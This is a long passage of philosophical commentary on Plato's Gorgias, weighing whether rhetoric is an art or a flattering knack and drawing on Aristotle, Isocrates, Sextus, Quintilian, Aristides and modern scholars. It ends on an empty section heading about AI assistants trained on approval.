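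The comparison with boxing therefore answers neither charge. Boxing could be a neutral power whether or not it has a good account of how to land a punch. And because boxers do not have to please their opponents, Gorgias cannot use the comparison to show that rhetoric does not aim at pleasure.

### Replies that rhetoric has an account

Aristotle answers the charge that orators cannot give an account of what they do. At the start of the *Rhetoric* (1354a), he says that everyone accuses others and defends himself, some at random and some from habit. Since both sometimes succeed, it is possible to study why, and everyone would agree that such study is the work of an art. Socrates could have accepted every step of this argument, because he denied that orators know why they succeed, and Aristotle replies that somebody can find out.

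Aristotle takes up this task in Book II of the Rhetoric. To make people angry, he says, a speaker has to know what state of mind angry people are in, whom they get angry with, and over what. This account of the hearer's soul explains why one appeal works and another does not, but it does not tell the speaker whether he should make anyone angry. Aristotle had complained in his opening chapter that stirring a juror to anger or pity is like bending a ruler before using it, yet Book II explains how to stir these emotions. He hopes that truth and justice will usually win because they are naturally stronger. Even so, an unscrupulous reader of the book would be very like our flatterer with a full science of taste.

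Isocrates answered by questioning the standard. In *Against the Sophists*, he mocks teachers who treat speaking as if it were spelling. A word is always spelled with the same letters, whereas a good speech has to suit its occasion and say something new. He thinks he can teach students the basic forms from which speeches are composed without much difficulty, but choosing among them and catching the right moment requires practice and a bold mind that is good at forming opinions. Socrates describes the flatterer's soul in nearly the same words at *Gorgias* 463a. If Plato wrote later, as most critics think, he turned a rival's description of the ideal student into an insult.

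Roochnik concludes that for Isocrates rhetoric both is and is not an art. He defends this view by arguing that politics consists of situations nobody can foresee, so fixed rules would be the wrong kind of knowledge for it. But Socrates asks for causes, whereas the objection would be fair if he required fixed rules. A doctor who treats each patient differently can still explain why. An orator who senses the right moment but cannot explain what made it right has what Socrates calls a knack.

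### Sextus and Quintilian

Sextus Empiricus, a sceptical philosopher who wrote about a century after Quintilian, made the fullest ancient case that rhetoric is not an art. Roochnik compares the two because both drew on a common stock of arguments.

Sextus argues that rhetoric is not an art because an art regularly achieves its end, and when two trained orators oppose each other, one of them must lose. Quintilian answers that the orator's end is to speak well, which he can do and still lose the case, just as a pilot is still a pilot when a storm drives him off course. Sextus also mentions Demades, a boatman who became an excellent speaker without any lessons. Quintilian doubts that Demades was really untrained, since constant practice was a kind of teacher, and says he would have been better still with instruction. This shows that training helps, but Socrates never denied that practice makes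 people better at speaking, only that it gives them an account of what they are doing.

Another of Sextus' arguments conflates the two charges. He says that an art consists of truths and that the rules of rhetoric are false, because a speaker no more ought to make the judges angry than a person ought to steal. Jonathan Barnes, whose work Roochnik discusses, points out that Sextus confuses two meanings of "ought". It may be wrong to make the judges angry and still true that a speaker who wants to win ought to do it. The rules of rhetoric can therefore be true even if the practice is shameful.

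Quintilian concedes that orators sometimes say what is false, but he argues that they know it is false. Hannibal was not deceived when he made the Romans think he was retreating, and Cicero, who boasted of having thrown dust in the jurors' eyes, could hardly have done so without understanding the case himself. This answers the charge of ignorance well but makes the charge of flattery worse, because the better a speaker understands the truth, the more deliberately he misleads the jury.

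Sextus makes the moral charge that rhetoric is useless to cities and weakens respect for their laws. Quintilian's definition of rhetoric answers this charge. He notes in 2.15 that if rhetoric were just the power to persuade by speaking, prostitutes, flatterers and seducers would have it too. He prefers to call it the science of speaking well, and he holds that only a good man can speak well. This definition excludes flatterers from rhetoric, though they can still speak in court. Socrates could accept it and still say that hardly anyone in Athens had ever practised rhetoric. He comes close to saying this when he tells Callicles about a true rhetoric that no one has yet seen.

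### Aristides on leading the crowd

Aelius Aristides does not think much depends on the word "art". He argues that an activity can be admirable without being an art, and he gives examples that Plato would find awkward. The priestess at Delphi has no art of prophecy and cannot explain what she says, and poets compose by inspiration, as Plato himself had written. If a god can give people something better than art, then it is no disgrace to be unable to give an account of what one does. This is an effective argument against the view that a knack must be contemptible, but it does not help a juror tell an inspired speaker from one who only sounds inspired.

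He takes the charge of flattery more seriously. A flatterer, he argues, follows the wishes of the person he flatters, while an orator tells the crowd what to do and often has to oppose it. He also argues that people invented oratory so that the weak could get justice by persuasion from those who would otherwise take what they wanted by force. Of all the ancient replies, this one deals most directly with what orators aim at, and it is true of some speakers, such as a man who talks the Assembly out of a war it is eager to fight. But a speaker can also lead a crowd by finding its strongest wish and appealing to that one against the others, so changing the crowd's mind does not prove that he did it any good.

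## Why an ignorant judge prefers the imitation

An orator can change a crowd's mind without doing it any good, and the crowd may never find out. Socrates explains why when he describes flattery to Polus. He imagines a contest that the wrong man wins because of who is judging.

### The contest before children

Plato puts a cook and a doctor in front of a panel of boys, or of men with no more sense than boys (464d–e). The panel has to decide whether the cook or the doctor knows which foods are good and bad for people. Socrates says the doctor would starve to death, presumably because nobody would hire him.

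The boys cannot tell who understands food, so they decide whose food they like better. They may well be right about that, but they are wrong to think it settles who understands food. Chafets and a Princeton dissertation, *Pleasure, Persuasion and the Good in Plato's "Gorgias"* (2004), both attribute the success of rhetoric to this confusion of pleasure with benefit.

The judges' ignorance matters too. Gorgias has already agreed (459a) that the orator will be more convincing than the doctor only to people who do not know about health. Dow infers that Socrates could in principle accept a persuasive speech to a large audience of experts.

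The cook therefore needs judges who both lack the art of medicine and judge by immediate pleasure. A doctor might enjoy the cook's honey cakes more than anything his colleague prescribes, but he would still know that his colleague was the one who understood food. A father who had never studied medicine might also choose correctly if he ignored the taste and asked which of the two had made people well.

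In ordinary life, children's choices do not leave doctors to starve, because parents decide for their children, but no higher authority could correct an Athenian jury's verdict.

### If the body were the judge

Plato takes the thought further at 465c–d. If the soul were not in charge of the body, Socrates says, and the body had to distinguish cookery from medicine by how much each gratified it, everything would be jumbled together, as Anaxagoras described. Anaxagoras, an earlier philosopher, taught that all things were mixed until Mind began to separate them, and in Socrates' example the soul has that role.

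The boys choose the wrong man, but they can tell the cook from the doctor. If the body judged by itself, it could not tell cookery from medicine. It would rank everything from nasty to delicious and place medicine near the bottom, as a badly cooked dish. More practice at tasting would not help, because cookery and medicine differ in what they do to the body afterwards.

This is harder to apply to speeches. A man can find a drink delicious and still decide not to have it, so his soul can overrule his palate. But when a juror listens to a speech, his soul both enjoys it and has to assess it. Socrates does not say what could overrule the soul's own pleasure. In the fable of the leaky jar, he mentions a part of the soul that has desires, which suggests that another part might not share them, but he does not use that idea here.

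### Illness and misplaced blame

Even the pain of illness may not turn a judge who cares only about feelings against the cook whose bad food caused it. Near the end of the dialogue (518c–e), Socrates tells Callicles that caterers may stuff and fatten people, who praise them for it and later lose even the flesh they started with. Because the illness comes long after the meals, the victims do not connect the two. They blame whoever happens to be with them and giving advice at the time, harm those advisers if they can, and go on praising the caterers.

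When a cook's bad food makes a man sick, the person then advising him is quite likely to be a doctor. If the man blames his current adviser, the food damages the doctor's reputation and leaves the cook's untouched.

*We are the Disease* (Ricciardone, 2014) prints the Greek of this passage, which echoes Polus in a way that is easy to miss in English. Polus had said that inexperience makes our lives go by chance. Here the victims make their mistake through *apeiria* (inexperience), and they blame whoever "chances" to be present, a verb related to *tyche* (chance). Plato may or may not have intended the echo, but it is apt. These people have plenty of experience of eating, but they lack experience in tracing an illness back to its cause.

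Socrates then applies the story to Athens (518e–519b). He says that people credit Themistocles, Cimon and Pericles with making the city great and do not notice that it is swollen and festering. These leaders, he says, filled it with harbours, arsenals, walls and tribute without any regard for temperance or justice. When the attack of weakness comes, the Athenians will praise these leaders and blame their advisers at the time. Socrates warns Callicles that they may seize him, and Socrates' friend Alcibiades too. Plato's readers knew that Athens had lost its war with Sparta in 404 BC, along with its empire, most of its fleet and its walls. Ricciardone takes the "original flesh" to be Athens as it was before the empire.

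Socrates offers no evidence here that the walls and tribute caused Athens' later collapse, and he admits that Callicles and Alcibiades may be partly to blame for it. The historian Thucydides thought that Pericles had led Athens well and that his successors ruined it, so the same events can support the opposite verdict. To show that Thucydides was wrong, Socrates would need to know what harbours and tribute do to the people who enjoy them. The cause of a fever is easier to find because doctors can compare patients, whereas nobody could compare Athens with a second Athens that had never built an empire.

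### An example with numbers

Suppose a man has two possible advisers. We give each adviser two invented scores, one for the pleasure he gives the man today and one for what a year of his advice would do to the man's health.

| Adviser | Pleasure today | Effect on health next year |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | +8 | −20 |
| Doctor | −2 | +10 |

The man samples what the cook and the doctor offer, follows the cook for a year, and falls ill. He then calls in the doctor, who gives him the same bitter drink as before. His verdict depends on when he gives it and whom he blames for the illness.

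| When he votes | Cook's total | Doctor's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | −2 | cook, by 10 |
| After a year, blaming the cook | 8 − 20 = −12 | −2 | doctor, by 10 |
| After a year, blaming the doctor | 8 | −2 − 20 = −22 | cook, by 30 |

Waiting a year corrects the man's verdict if he rightly blames the cook. If he blames the doctor instead, the cook now wins by three times his original margin. The man never followed the doctor's advice long enough to benefit, so the doctor's +10 does not appear in any of the totals, and even a man who blames the cook chooses the doctor only as the lesser evil.

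Socrates would not agree to add pleasure and health, but the two later verdicts do not depend on adding them. If only health counts, the cook scores −20 and the doctor 0 when the man blames the cook, and the scores are reversed when he blames the doctor. How long the harm takes to appear matters much more. A man who is sick an hour after dinner knows whom to blame, so a cook whose food harms people that fast soon loses his customers, while cooks whose food does no harm or harms slowly keep winning.

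### How the flatterer comes to resemble his public

The audience's verdict also affects the person trying to please them. Plato introduces this with a joke about love (481d–e). Socrates says he is in love with Alcibiades and with philosophy, while Callicles loves the Athenian *demos*, or people, and a handsome young man called Demos. According to *Dramatis personae*, a set of notes on the dialogue's speakers, this Demos was the son of Plato's stepfather, Pyrilampes. Callicles cannot contradict either of his loves. If the Assembly disagrees with him, he changes sides and says what it wants to hear.

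Socrates says that Alcibiades is always changing his views too, but that philosophy always says the same thing. He then warns Callicles that unless Callicles refutes it, he will be in discord with himself all his life (482b–c). Socrates would rather have his lyre out of tune, and any number of people disagreeing with him, than contradict himself.

This is awkward for Callicles, who thinks that the superior man should rule the many, because in the Assembly the many decide what he says. It also gives Socrates an answer to Aristides, who thought that an orator leads his hearers, whereas a flatterer follows them. Callicles may intend to lead the Assembly, but he gives way when his hearers object.

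At 513a–c Socrates makes the stronger claim that nobody can teach Callicles an art that will give him great power in Athens while he remains unlike the Athenians. To win any genuine friendship from the people, he must be like them by nature and not merely imitate them. Socrates fears that Callicles may lose what he holds most dear in gaining power, as the witches of Thessaly were said to ruin themselves by drawing down the moon. Schofield (2023) notes in *Callicles' Return* that scholars have discussed this last phase of the argument with Callicles much less than the earlier phases.

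Socrates' reason is that people enjoy speeches that suit their own character and dislike speeches that suit someone else's. Rhetoric can therefore please and flatter people without compliments or fine phrases, by telling them that they are right to want what they want. The Princeton dissertation describes how Socrates' questions do the opposite, frustrating people's desire to have their values and way of life confirmed. Callicles then says that Socrates seems right but that he does not quite believe him. Socrates blames the love of the *demos* in Callicles' soul.

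If audiences enjoy speeches that suit their character, this only shows that the speech has to resemble them, and the speaker might just be a good actor. *Dramatis personae* calls Callicles' courtship of the people opportunistic and his views "anything but democratic". McCornack, in *Socratic Callicles, Calliclean Socrates*, argues that Callicles and Socrates share much the same critique of Athenian democracy. Socrates could answer that nobody can keep up an act in front of the same audience for a whole career. He could also say that Callicles already wants what the Athenians want and is only more open about it.

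Demulder, in *The philosopher coming out of the corner*, finds a different kind of friendship in the conversation with Callicles, which goes with frankness and contrasts with flattery. Socrates can offer Callicles this friendship because he is willing to contradict him, but Callicles cannot offer it to the Athenians if he drops an opinion as soon as they dislike it.

### Are audiences like children?

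Unlike the children in Socrates' comparison, Athenian jurors were grown men who had run farms and workshops or rowed in the fleet, and many had sat through dozens of trials. Ricciardone thinks that the image of the doctor before a jury of children, which Plato later has Socrates apply to his own trial, expresses an anti-democratic vision in which one wise man leads an ignorant and infantile mass. The comparison also assumes that ordinary citizens know as little about governing a city as boys know about diet, which is what Socrates needs to show.

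Socrates later argues from history that no Athenian leader, past or present, has made the citizens better, and he takes this to show something general about public speaking. Dow accepts that this is Socrates' reasoning but points out that we might fault it, because even if no leader has succeeded so far, that does not prove it impossible.

In the *Politics* (III.11), Aristotle argues that many ordinary people may together judge better than a few good men, just as a dinner to which many people contribute can be better than one that a single person pays for. Each has some share of virtue and good sense, and when they meet they become like one man with many feet, hands and senses. Aristotle says this makes the many better judges of music and poetry, because different people understand different parts of a work and between them they understand the whole.

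Aristotle says the argument cannot apply to every crowd, because some groups of people are hardly better than animals. Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, accordingly takes him to be arguing that at least some multitude makes better political decisions than the few best citizens. Aristotle thinks it dangerous to let the many hold the highest offices, but also dangerous to shut them out, since a city full of excluded poor men is full of enemies. He approves of Solon, the early Athenian lawgiver, who let the people elect officials and call them to account but did not let them hold office individually.

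The shared dinner is a good answer to Socrates when people make different mistakes. One juror notices that a witness has changed his story, another knows what a field is worth, and a third remembers the defendant's father. Their votes could combine this knowledge even without discussion. Combining votes helps much less when a speech appeals to something that nearly all the jurors want. If five hundred boys all like honey, a majority vote among them is no more reliable about diet than one boy's opinion. Flattery works by appealing to a pleasure its audience shares, so it tends to produce mistakes that adding more voters does not correct.

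Aristotle makes a second reply in the *Rhetoric* (1355a). He says that people have a sufficient natural capacity for the truth and mostly reach it. He also thinks truth and justice are the stronger side, so if a court decides badly, those who spoke for truth and justice have themselves to blame. By this reasoning, the doctor competing with the cook should learn to speak. But Aristotle adds that even the most exact knowledge would not easily persuade some audiences, because knowledge persuades by teaching, and some people cannot be taught. A speaker has to start from what such an audience already believes.

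Aristotle and Socrates therefore both think that a speaker cannot turn a crowd into experts, but Aristotle thinks the speaker can usually lead it to the right verdict anyway. That is plausible when the jurors have the evidence in front of them, as when two witnesses disagree about who struck first, but less plausible when the truth concerns an illness that will appear next year and one of the speakers is offering dinner now. Even if people mostly reach the truth, they may regularly miss it in cases like this.

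### What the diner can judge

Aristotle also considers an objection Socrates might have made, that only a doctor can tell whether another doctor has treated a patient correctly, so perhaps only experts should elect officials or hold them to account. He first replies that an educated man who has studied medicine without practising it can judge too. He then says that the maker is not the only judge of some products, and may not be the best one. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

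The house and the feast suit his purpose better than the rudder, which is a poor example because a pilot has an art of his own. Someone who lives in a house knows that the roof leaks over the bed, whatever the builder tells him, and a guest knows whether he enjoyed the fish.

But Aristotle's guest judges whether the feast was good to eat, whereas Socrates' boys have to decide who knows which foods are healthy. The guest can be the best judge of the first question and still be a very bad judge of the second. He needs no art to know that the sauce pleased him, and the cook could not sensibly tell him otherwise.

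Even on matters of taste, the guest's authority has limits. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (178d–e), Socrates argues that while a banquet is still being prepared, the cook can judge better than an untrained guest how pleasant it will be. The guest knows best what he is enjoying or has enjoyed, but predicting what he will enjoy takes experience of cooking.

His authority over his own health is narrower still. He knows that his stomach hurts and when the pain began, and a doctor who ignored him would lose useful evidence. But he may be ill before he feels anything, and when he does feel pain, he may not know which meal caused it. He can help judge whether a treatment has worked once enough time has passed, but without some knowledge of medicine he is a poor judge of which treatment to choose.

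Citizens can judge some political questions from experience. They know whether the harbour is crowded and whether bread costs too much, and they can judge an official on such things much as a man judges the house he lives in. Aristotle's case for letting them call officials to account is strong here. But Socrates thinks the purpose of politics is to care for the citizens' souls, and he would say that citizens can be as wrong about the condition of their souls as a guest who feels well after a rich dinner can be about his health.

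## What genuine care of the soul requires

If citizens can be wrong about the condition of their souls, their souls must actually be in some condition. Socrates told Gorgias that a soul can be in good condition, but he explains what this means only at 503d–504e, where he compares a good speaker with other craftsmen.

### Order in a body and in a soul

Socrates says that a craftsman chooses his materials to give his work a certain form, rather than at random. A builder or shipwright makes one part fit another until the whole thing is in order, and trainers and doctors do the same with the body. Callicles agrees that order makes a house or a ship good, and that this must be true of bodies and souls as well. Socrates says that order in the body produces health and strength, while order in the soul is lawfulness, which makes people just and self-controlled ("temperance" in Lamb's translation).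 A good speaker keeps this aim in mind in everything he says to people, gives them or takes from them.

Defining self-control as good order within the soul was apparently new. Möbus cites the classicist Helen North, who found no earlier example. The definition gives Socrates a standard for the soul that does not depend on how a person feels. But the comparison with houses and ships doesn't show that the standard is justice. A pirate ship can be as orderly as a merchant ship, and a patient swindler may organise all his desires around one large fraud. Socrates later adds that each thing becomes good through the order that belongs to it (506d–e). This excludes the swindler only if we already know that the order belonging to a soul is a just one.

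Socrates comes closer to giving a reason at 507e, where he says that a man who never restrains his desires lives like a robber and cannot be a friend to any man or god, because he cannot share anything. Someone whose wants never end will eventually want what belongs to other people, so unlimited appetites tend to make people unjust. This is a good argument against Callicles, who recommends unlimited appetites, but it doesn't apply to the swindler, who limits his.

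Socrates must also show that order in the soul is good for the person who has it, and not only for others, because genuine care has to benefit the person who receives it. He argues that a self-controlled man does what is fitting, so he is just towards men, pious towards gods, and brave (507a–c). Such a man is completely good, a good man does well, and whoever does well is happy. The Greek for "do well" can mean either "act well" or "fare well". Lamb thinks Plato used the double meaning on purpose, to suggest that happiness depends on virtue. Someone who doubts that just people always fare well will need a further argument.

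### What the doctor forbids

Doctors generally let a healthy man eat and drink as much as he likes, but hardly ever a sick man (505a). Socrates argues that, in the same way, we should keep a soul from what it desires while it is foolish, unrestrained and unjust, and let it do only what will make it better. Callicles accepts that keeping a person from what he desires is correcting him, and Socrates concludes that correction is better for the soul than the licence Callicles has been praising. Callicles says he has no idea what Socrates means and tells him to ask someone else. Socrates remarks that Callicles cannot bear to be helped, or to undergo the correction they are discussing.

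The Greek verb for "correct" here is *kolazein*, which normally means "punish". Renaud, in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias*, argues that Socrates uses it both for the penalties that courts impose and for refutation, which frees a person from ignorance. Callicles is undergoing the second kind, as Socrates keeps refuting his opinions by questioning him.

Möbus takes restriction to be only the first part of the treatment. It stops the soul from getting worse but does not by itself change the soul's desires, so the carer then has to redirect them, which Socrates calls the one business of a good citizen (517b). She compares this with Xenophon's report that Socrates cured people of greed and other vices by making them desire virtue. She also stresses that Socrates prescribes abstinence only for people whose appetites are insatiable.

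The *Gorgias* contains much less about looking after a soul that is already well. Renaud observes that Socrates often mentions medicine and justice, the arts that restore good condition, and seldom gymnastics and legislation, the arts that maintain it. This is odd, given that Socrates ranks legislation above judicature. The reason may be that he is talking to Callicles, who he thinks needs a cure.

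### Judging a carer by results

Socrates wants Callicles to show some earlier work before he takes on public business (514a–515b). If the two of them offered to build walls or temples for Athens, they would have to say who had taught them and show what they had built for private clients. If they applied to be public doctors, people would ask whether they had ever cured anyone, slave or free. Starting with the public would be like learning pottery on a large wine jar, where a beginner's mistake wastes the most clay. Socrates therefore asks Callicles to name one unjust or foolish person he has made better. Callicles replies that Socrates only wants to win.

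Callicles has already named Themistocles, Cimon, Miltiades and Pericles as good statesmen of the past. Socrates answers that if they were good, they must have left the Athenians better than they found them. He has heard that Pericles made people idle, cowardly, talkative and greedy by introducing payment for public service. Callicles dismisses this as the talk of men who admire Sparta, so Socrates turns to something they both know. The Athenians thought well of Pericles at first, but near the end of his life they convicted him of embezzlement and almost condemned him to death.

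Socrates compares Pericles to a herdsman (516a–d). A man who takes over gentle donkeys and leaves them kicking and biting is a bad keeper. Human beings are animals too, Socrates argues, and Pericles had charge of them. Since people who are just are gentle, the Athenians must have become wilder and less just in his care, because they turned on him. The other three statesmen did no better. The Athenians ostracised Cimon, which meant banishing him for ten years, and did the same to Themistocles before exiling him for good. They sentenced Miltiades, who had won the battle of Marathon, to be thrown into a pit, and only the presiding official saved him. Socrates says that good charioteers who stay in the chariot in their first race do not fall out later, after they have trained their horses.

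Whether anyone has improved is a reasonable test of people who claim to improve others, but the evidence against Pericles is poor. If he had embezzled, the Athenians were right to convict him, and their verdict does not show that they had become unjust. If he had not, the verdict was unjust, but a single unjust verdict is weak evidence of how a whole people had changed over thirty years. Thucydides says that they fined Pericles when they were suffering from war and plague, and soon elected him general again, so they may have turned on a good leader because they were suffering.

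Socrates also assumes that a leader has as much control over citizens as a herdsman has over donkeys. He claims that no city has ever treated its leader unjustly, because a leader who had made the citizens just would have nothing to fear from them (519b–d). But parents, poets, neighbours and rival politicians also influence citizens, so a leader might improve them a good deal and still be unable to overcome the others' influence.

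Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates praises another statesman, Aristides, for staying just when he had the power to do wrong (526a–b). This Aristides fought against the Persians and lived centuries before the orator of the same name. Socrates does not mention that the Athenians ostracised him too. He does not contradict himself, since he never says that Aristides improved anybody. But if a city can banish a leader as just as Aristides, banishment is weak evidence that a leader governed badly.

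### Bakers, shipwrights and the arts that direct them

Callicles protests that no living politician has achieved anything like what those four men did. Socrates agrees that, as servants of the city, they were better than their successors, because they were cleverer at providing ships, walls and arsenals (517b–c). But he says they failed to change what the city wanted and to persuade or compel the citizens to do what would make them better.

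Socrates explains the difference through the care of the body, where medicine and gymnastics ought to direct trades such as baking and cooking. The baker can bake the same loaf as before, but the doctor decides who should eat it, when, and how much. A thick gruel with cheese and honey is wrong for a man with a high fever, but it might suit him a week later, when he needs to regain his strength. The cook can be useful without understanding the fever, as long as he takes instructions from somebody who does.

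The same should be true of shipwrights and wall-builders. A wall protects just citizens as well as greedy ones, so Socrates has no good reason to object to walls in themselves, although he calls them "trash" at 519a. By his own comparison, he should complain that the people who decided what to build did not know what was good for the Athenians.

Speaking could also serve an art, as it did when Gorgias persuaded his brother's patients to accept the treatment their doctor had chosen. Dow compares this with Plato's *Statesman*, where rhetoric is subordinate to the art of ruling. Socrates never objects to what Gorgias did for those patients. A speaker who knows nothing about the soul could therefore do good if someone who did know told him what to argue for. Nobody had that role in the Athenian Assembly, where speakers chose their own aims.

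### What true rhetoric is

Callicles first suggests that some speakers care about the citizens and others do not (503a). Socrates accepts the distinction and says that one kind of rhetoric is flattery, while the other is the noble effort to make the citizens' souls as good as possible by saying what is best, whether or not the audience enjoys it. He calls this noble kind "a rhetoric you never yet saw". At 517a he says that the four statesmen practised neither kind. He argues that the noble kind would have saved them from being thrown out, and he presumably means that skilled flatterers would have stayed in favour too.

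Scholars disagree about whether Socrates is recommending a better sort of public speaking. Dow thinks he is not. Callicles needs an example of good oratory to defend a career in politics, and on Dow's reading Socrates describes good oratory in detail only to show that none exists. From 517c onwards Socrates turns from good rhetoric to true politics, which turns out to be the kind of conversation he already practises. Dow's main evidence is that Socrates presents Callicles with a choice between two lives, one of public speaking and one of philosophy (500c). If Socrates approved of a reformed kind of public speaking, there would be a third life to choose. Dow also points out that when Aristotle mentions the *Gorgias* in his *Rhetoric*, he refers to its attack on rhetoric and never to a good kind.

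Renaud also thinks that true rhetoric is Socratic conversation, specifically refutation, but he thinks Socrates uses the name seriously and reveals its meaning in stages. At an early stage, Socrates tells Polus that if rhetoric has any use, it is for a wrongdoer to accuse himself, his family and his friends, so that punishment can rid them of injustice (480b–d). Dow treats this as one of a few bizarre exceptions, along with Socrates' suggestion that we could harm an unjust enemy by getting him acquitted. Renaud notices that Socrates repeats the language of getting rid of injustice when he describes the good orator at 504d–e. He concludes that true rhetoric has the same task of accusing and correcting, and that Socrates carries it out by asking questions.

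Some details of that description fit a conversation rather badly. The good orator gives things to his fellow citizens and takes things away from them, as an official might. The good citizen of 517b compels people as well as persuading them. Dow suggests that the giving and taking are optional, since Socrates says only that the orator may do them. Dow also suggests that Socrates himself gives people a desire for virtue and takes away their false belief that they know things. This is possible, but someone who had never heard of Socrates would take the passage to be about a statesman.

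Socrates makes several long speeches, even though he asks both Gorgias and Polus to keep their answers short. This seems inconsistent if true rhetoric is conversation. Renaud quotes a character in one of Cicero's dialogues who says that Plato seemed to be the greatest of orators while he was making fun of them. Irani argues in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato* that Socrates is consistent, because he objects to a speech's purpose and not to its length. Early in the dialogue, Socrates separates persuasion that teaches people from persuasion that merely convinces them (453d–455a). A long speech is acceptable if it helps someone understand. Socrates excuses his speech about the four arts by saying that Polus had not understood his short answers, and he tells Polus to speak at length too if he needs to (465e–466a). He also welcomes Callicles' attack on philosophy, the longest in the dialogue.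 Irani thinks he does so because Callicles supports it with reasons.

Irani seems right about length, and Dow could agree, since on his reading Socrates rejects only speeches to crowds. Socrates thinks there isn't time to teach an assembly, and a listener in a crowd of thousands cannot stop the speaker to say that he hasn't understood. Both obstacles come from how Athens ran its meetings, and a city could change that by allowing more time or letting people ask questions. The definition at 503a does not rule out a speech to such a meeting, even if Socrates never expected to hear one.

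### Whether the medicine can taste good

A true orator says what is best whether or not it is pleasant, so what he says will sometimes be pleasant. Whether a carer should try to make it pleasant is a separate question. Jessica Moss, whom Möbus quotes, thinks Socrates would refuse. If he asked an orator for help, he would be like a doctor asking a pastry chef to sweeten bitter medicine. The patient might swallow it more willingly, but the sweetness would strengthen the unhealthy appetites the medicine was supposed to cure. In her dissertation, *Pleasure, Persuasion and the Good in Plato's "Gorgias"*, Moss finds the dialogue pessimistic on this point, because nobody can use people's appetites to lead them to virtue. She thinks Plato turned instead to people's feelings of shame and admiration.

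Möbus replies that the Greek word implies someone who cooks ordinary food, and that a doctor would gladly work with a cook who made a healthy dinner taste good. If all pleasure in food or speech strengthened bad appetites in everyone, Socrates ought to avoid it. But Xenophon says that Socrates enjoyed his meals, and in the *Gorgias* Socrates calls some bodily pleasures good. He also enlivens his own speeches with myths, bits of poetry, jokes and insults. Möbus suggests that good rhetoric could help justice as good cookery helps medicine, by making what is healthy pleasant.

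Whether pleasure is safe probably depends on the patient. Honey in a bitter drink does no harm to a man with a fever, and may get him to finish it. For a man whose illness comes from craving sweet things, the honey contributes to the illness. Möbus' examples mostly show that pleasure is safe for people like Socrates, whose appetites are already in order. Moss is thinking of people like Callicles, and Socrates believes that most Athenians are in a similar state. Möbus herself accepts that the same dish can be harmless to one person and make another worse.

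What the hearers enjoy also matters. A joke may keep a man listening while Socrates refutes his opinion, without confirming that opinion. Being told that he has been right all along is a much more dangerous pleasure, because it strengthens the belief that needs correcting. A carer can therefore amuse people without flattering them. But Socrates jokes throughout his conversation with Callicles, and Callicles is no better at the end of it.

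### Socrates as the only politician

At 521d Socrates says that he is one of the few Athenians, if not the only one, who attempts the true art of politics, since he speaks to people for their good and not for their pleasure. This is surprising because he told Polus earlier that he was no politician (473e). More seriously, he has also said that he does not know how matters stand with justice and injustice (509a). If an art requires knowledge and a rational account, it is hard to see how he can have the highest art.

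The Greek verb at 521d may mean "attempt" or "practise". Renaud reports that Terence Irwin and Shaw prefer "attempt", which would mean that Socrates is trying to practise an art he does not yet possess. Renaud holds instead that Socrates does have the knowledge he needs, because he knows how to conduct a refutation. He knows, for example, that people's statements must be consistent with each other and with their actions.

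In Renaud's answer, Socrates has an art of testing people's opinions. That is less than an art of caring for their souls, since someone can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. A doctor who could expose every false theory of fever would still need to know what to prescribe. "Attempt" therefore fits better with what Socrates says about his ignorance. He has arguments for his views, which he calls reasons of "steel and adamant", but he also relies partly on experience, since everyone he has met who denied those views ended up looking ridiculous.

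Socrates then imagines his own trial (521e–522c). He will be like a doctor whom a cook accuses before a jury of children. The cook tells the children that the doctor has cut, burned, starved and choked them and made them drink nasty medicine, while the cook has given them plenty of nice things. If the doctor truthfully answered that he did it all for their health, the children would shout him down. Socrates will likewise be accused of corrupting the young by confusing them and of insulting their elders, and he will have no pleasures to mention in his defence. Dow notes that the cook's word for confusing people also describes the effect of Socrates' questions. Socrates says that he would bear death easily if he died only for lack of flattery, because he has protected himself in the way that matters, by doing no wrong.

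This is hard to reconcile with what Socrates said about Pericles. He blamed Pericles, as the Athenians' keeper, when they condemned him, but he blames the children when they condemn the doctor. He could reply that Pericles had been in charge of Athens for many years, while he himself never governed it and could treat only people willing to talk to him. That difference is real, but Socrates must still meet the test he set Callicles, which was to name one person he had improved in private. Callicles is an obvious failure. Renaud explains that Callicles breaks the rules of discussion and is one of the incurable souls Socrates describes in his closing myth. If so, the patient is to blame, but Socrates did not allow Pericles that excuse. Irani thinks readers may still learn from the conversation, since they can accept what Callicles refuses to. Plato might have counted that as a result, though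 it comes too late to help Socrates in court.

The doctor's silence before a jury of children is a further difficulty. A doctor who cannot get anyone to take the medicine cures no one, however much he knows. Gorgias boasted of solving this problem for his brother by persuading the patients, and the free doctor in the *Laws* solves it by teaching them. Finding a way to explain the treatment is part of the care Socrates owes his patients if they are grown men, even if Socrates is right that children cannot learn medicine in an afternoon.

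### Overriding people's wishes

Socrates wants carers to keep sick souls from what they desire and to struggle with the citizens, and he allows them to use compulsion. To a modern reader this looks like paternalism, the practice of overriding people's choices for their own good. We usually think an adult may refuse even life-saving treatment and has at least as much right to decide what sort of person to be.

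Socrates' best answer is that nobody does wrong willingly, as he and Polus agreed and as he repeats at 509e. Everyone wants what is good for him, so a wrongdoer is mistaken about how to get it. If so, a carer who stops him frustrates a momentary desire but serves what he really wants. We accept this reasoning when we pull someone away from poison he has mistaken for wine. But it assumes that the carer knows what is harmful. Anyone who wanted to control other people could claim to be serving what they really want, and Socrates admits that he lacks the knowledge that would justify this claim.

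Socrates could also point out that he restricts only the sick. Doctors let healthy people eat as they please, and by his rule a just and self-controlled person could safely follow his own desires. This limits the paternalism much less than it seems to, because someone has to decide who is sick, and Socrates has found hardly anyone in Athens who is well. He also cannot leave the decision to the patient if the illness affects the patient's judgement.

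Socrates' own practice is much milder than the treatment he recommends. He cannot compel Callicles, and he can refute him only through Callicles' own answers. When he defines order in the soul, he tells Callicles to refute him if he is wrong and not to let him have his way (504c). In this he resembles the free doctor in the *Laws*, who prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. The objection is therefore strong against courts and officials who would correct people by force, but weak against Socrates' questioning.

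Even this kind of care depends on honest answers. Callicles agrees that restraint is better for a sick soul, but when Socrates applies the conclusion to him, Callicles says he was answering only to oblige Gorgias (505c), which means he was telling them what they wanted to hear. Socrates asks him to go on, but Callicles refuses, so Socrates has to finish the argument by answering his own questions.

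## How AI assistants are trained on approval, and what has been measured

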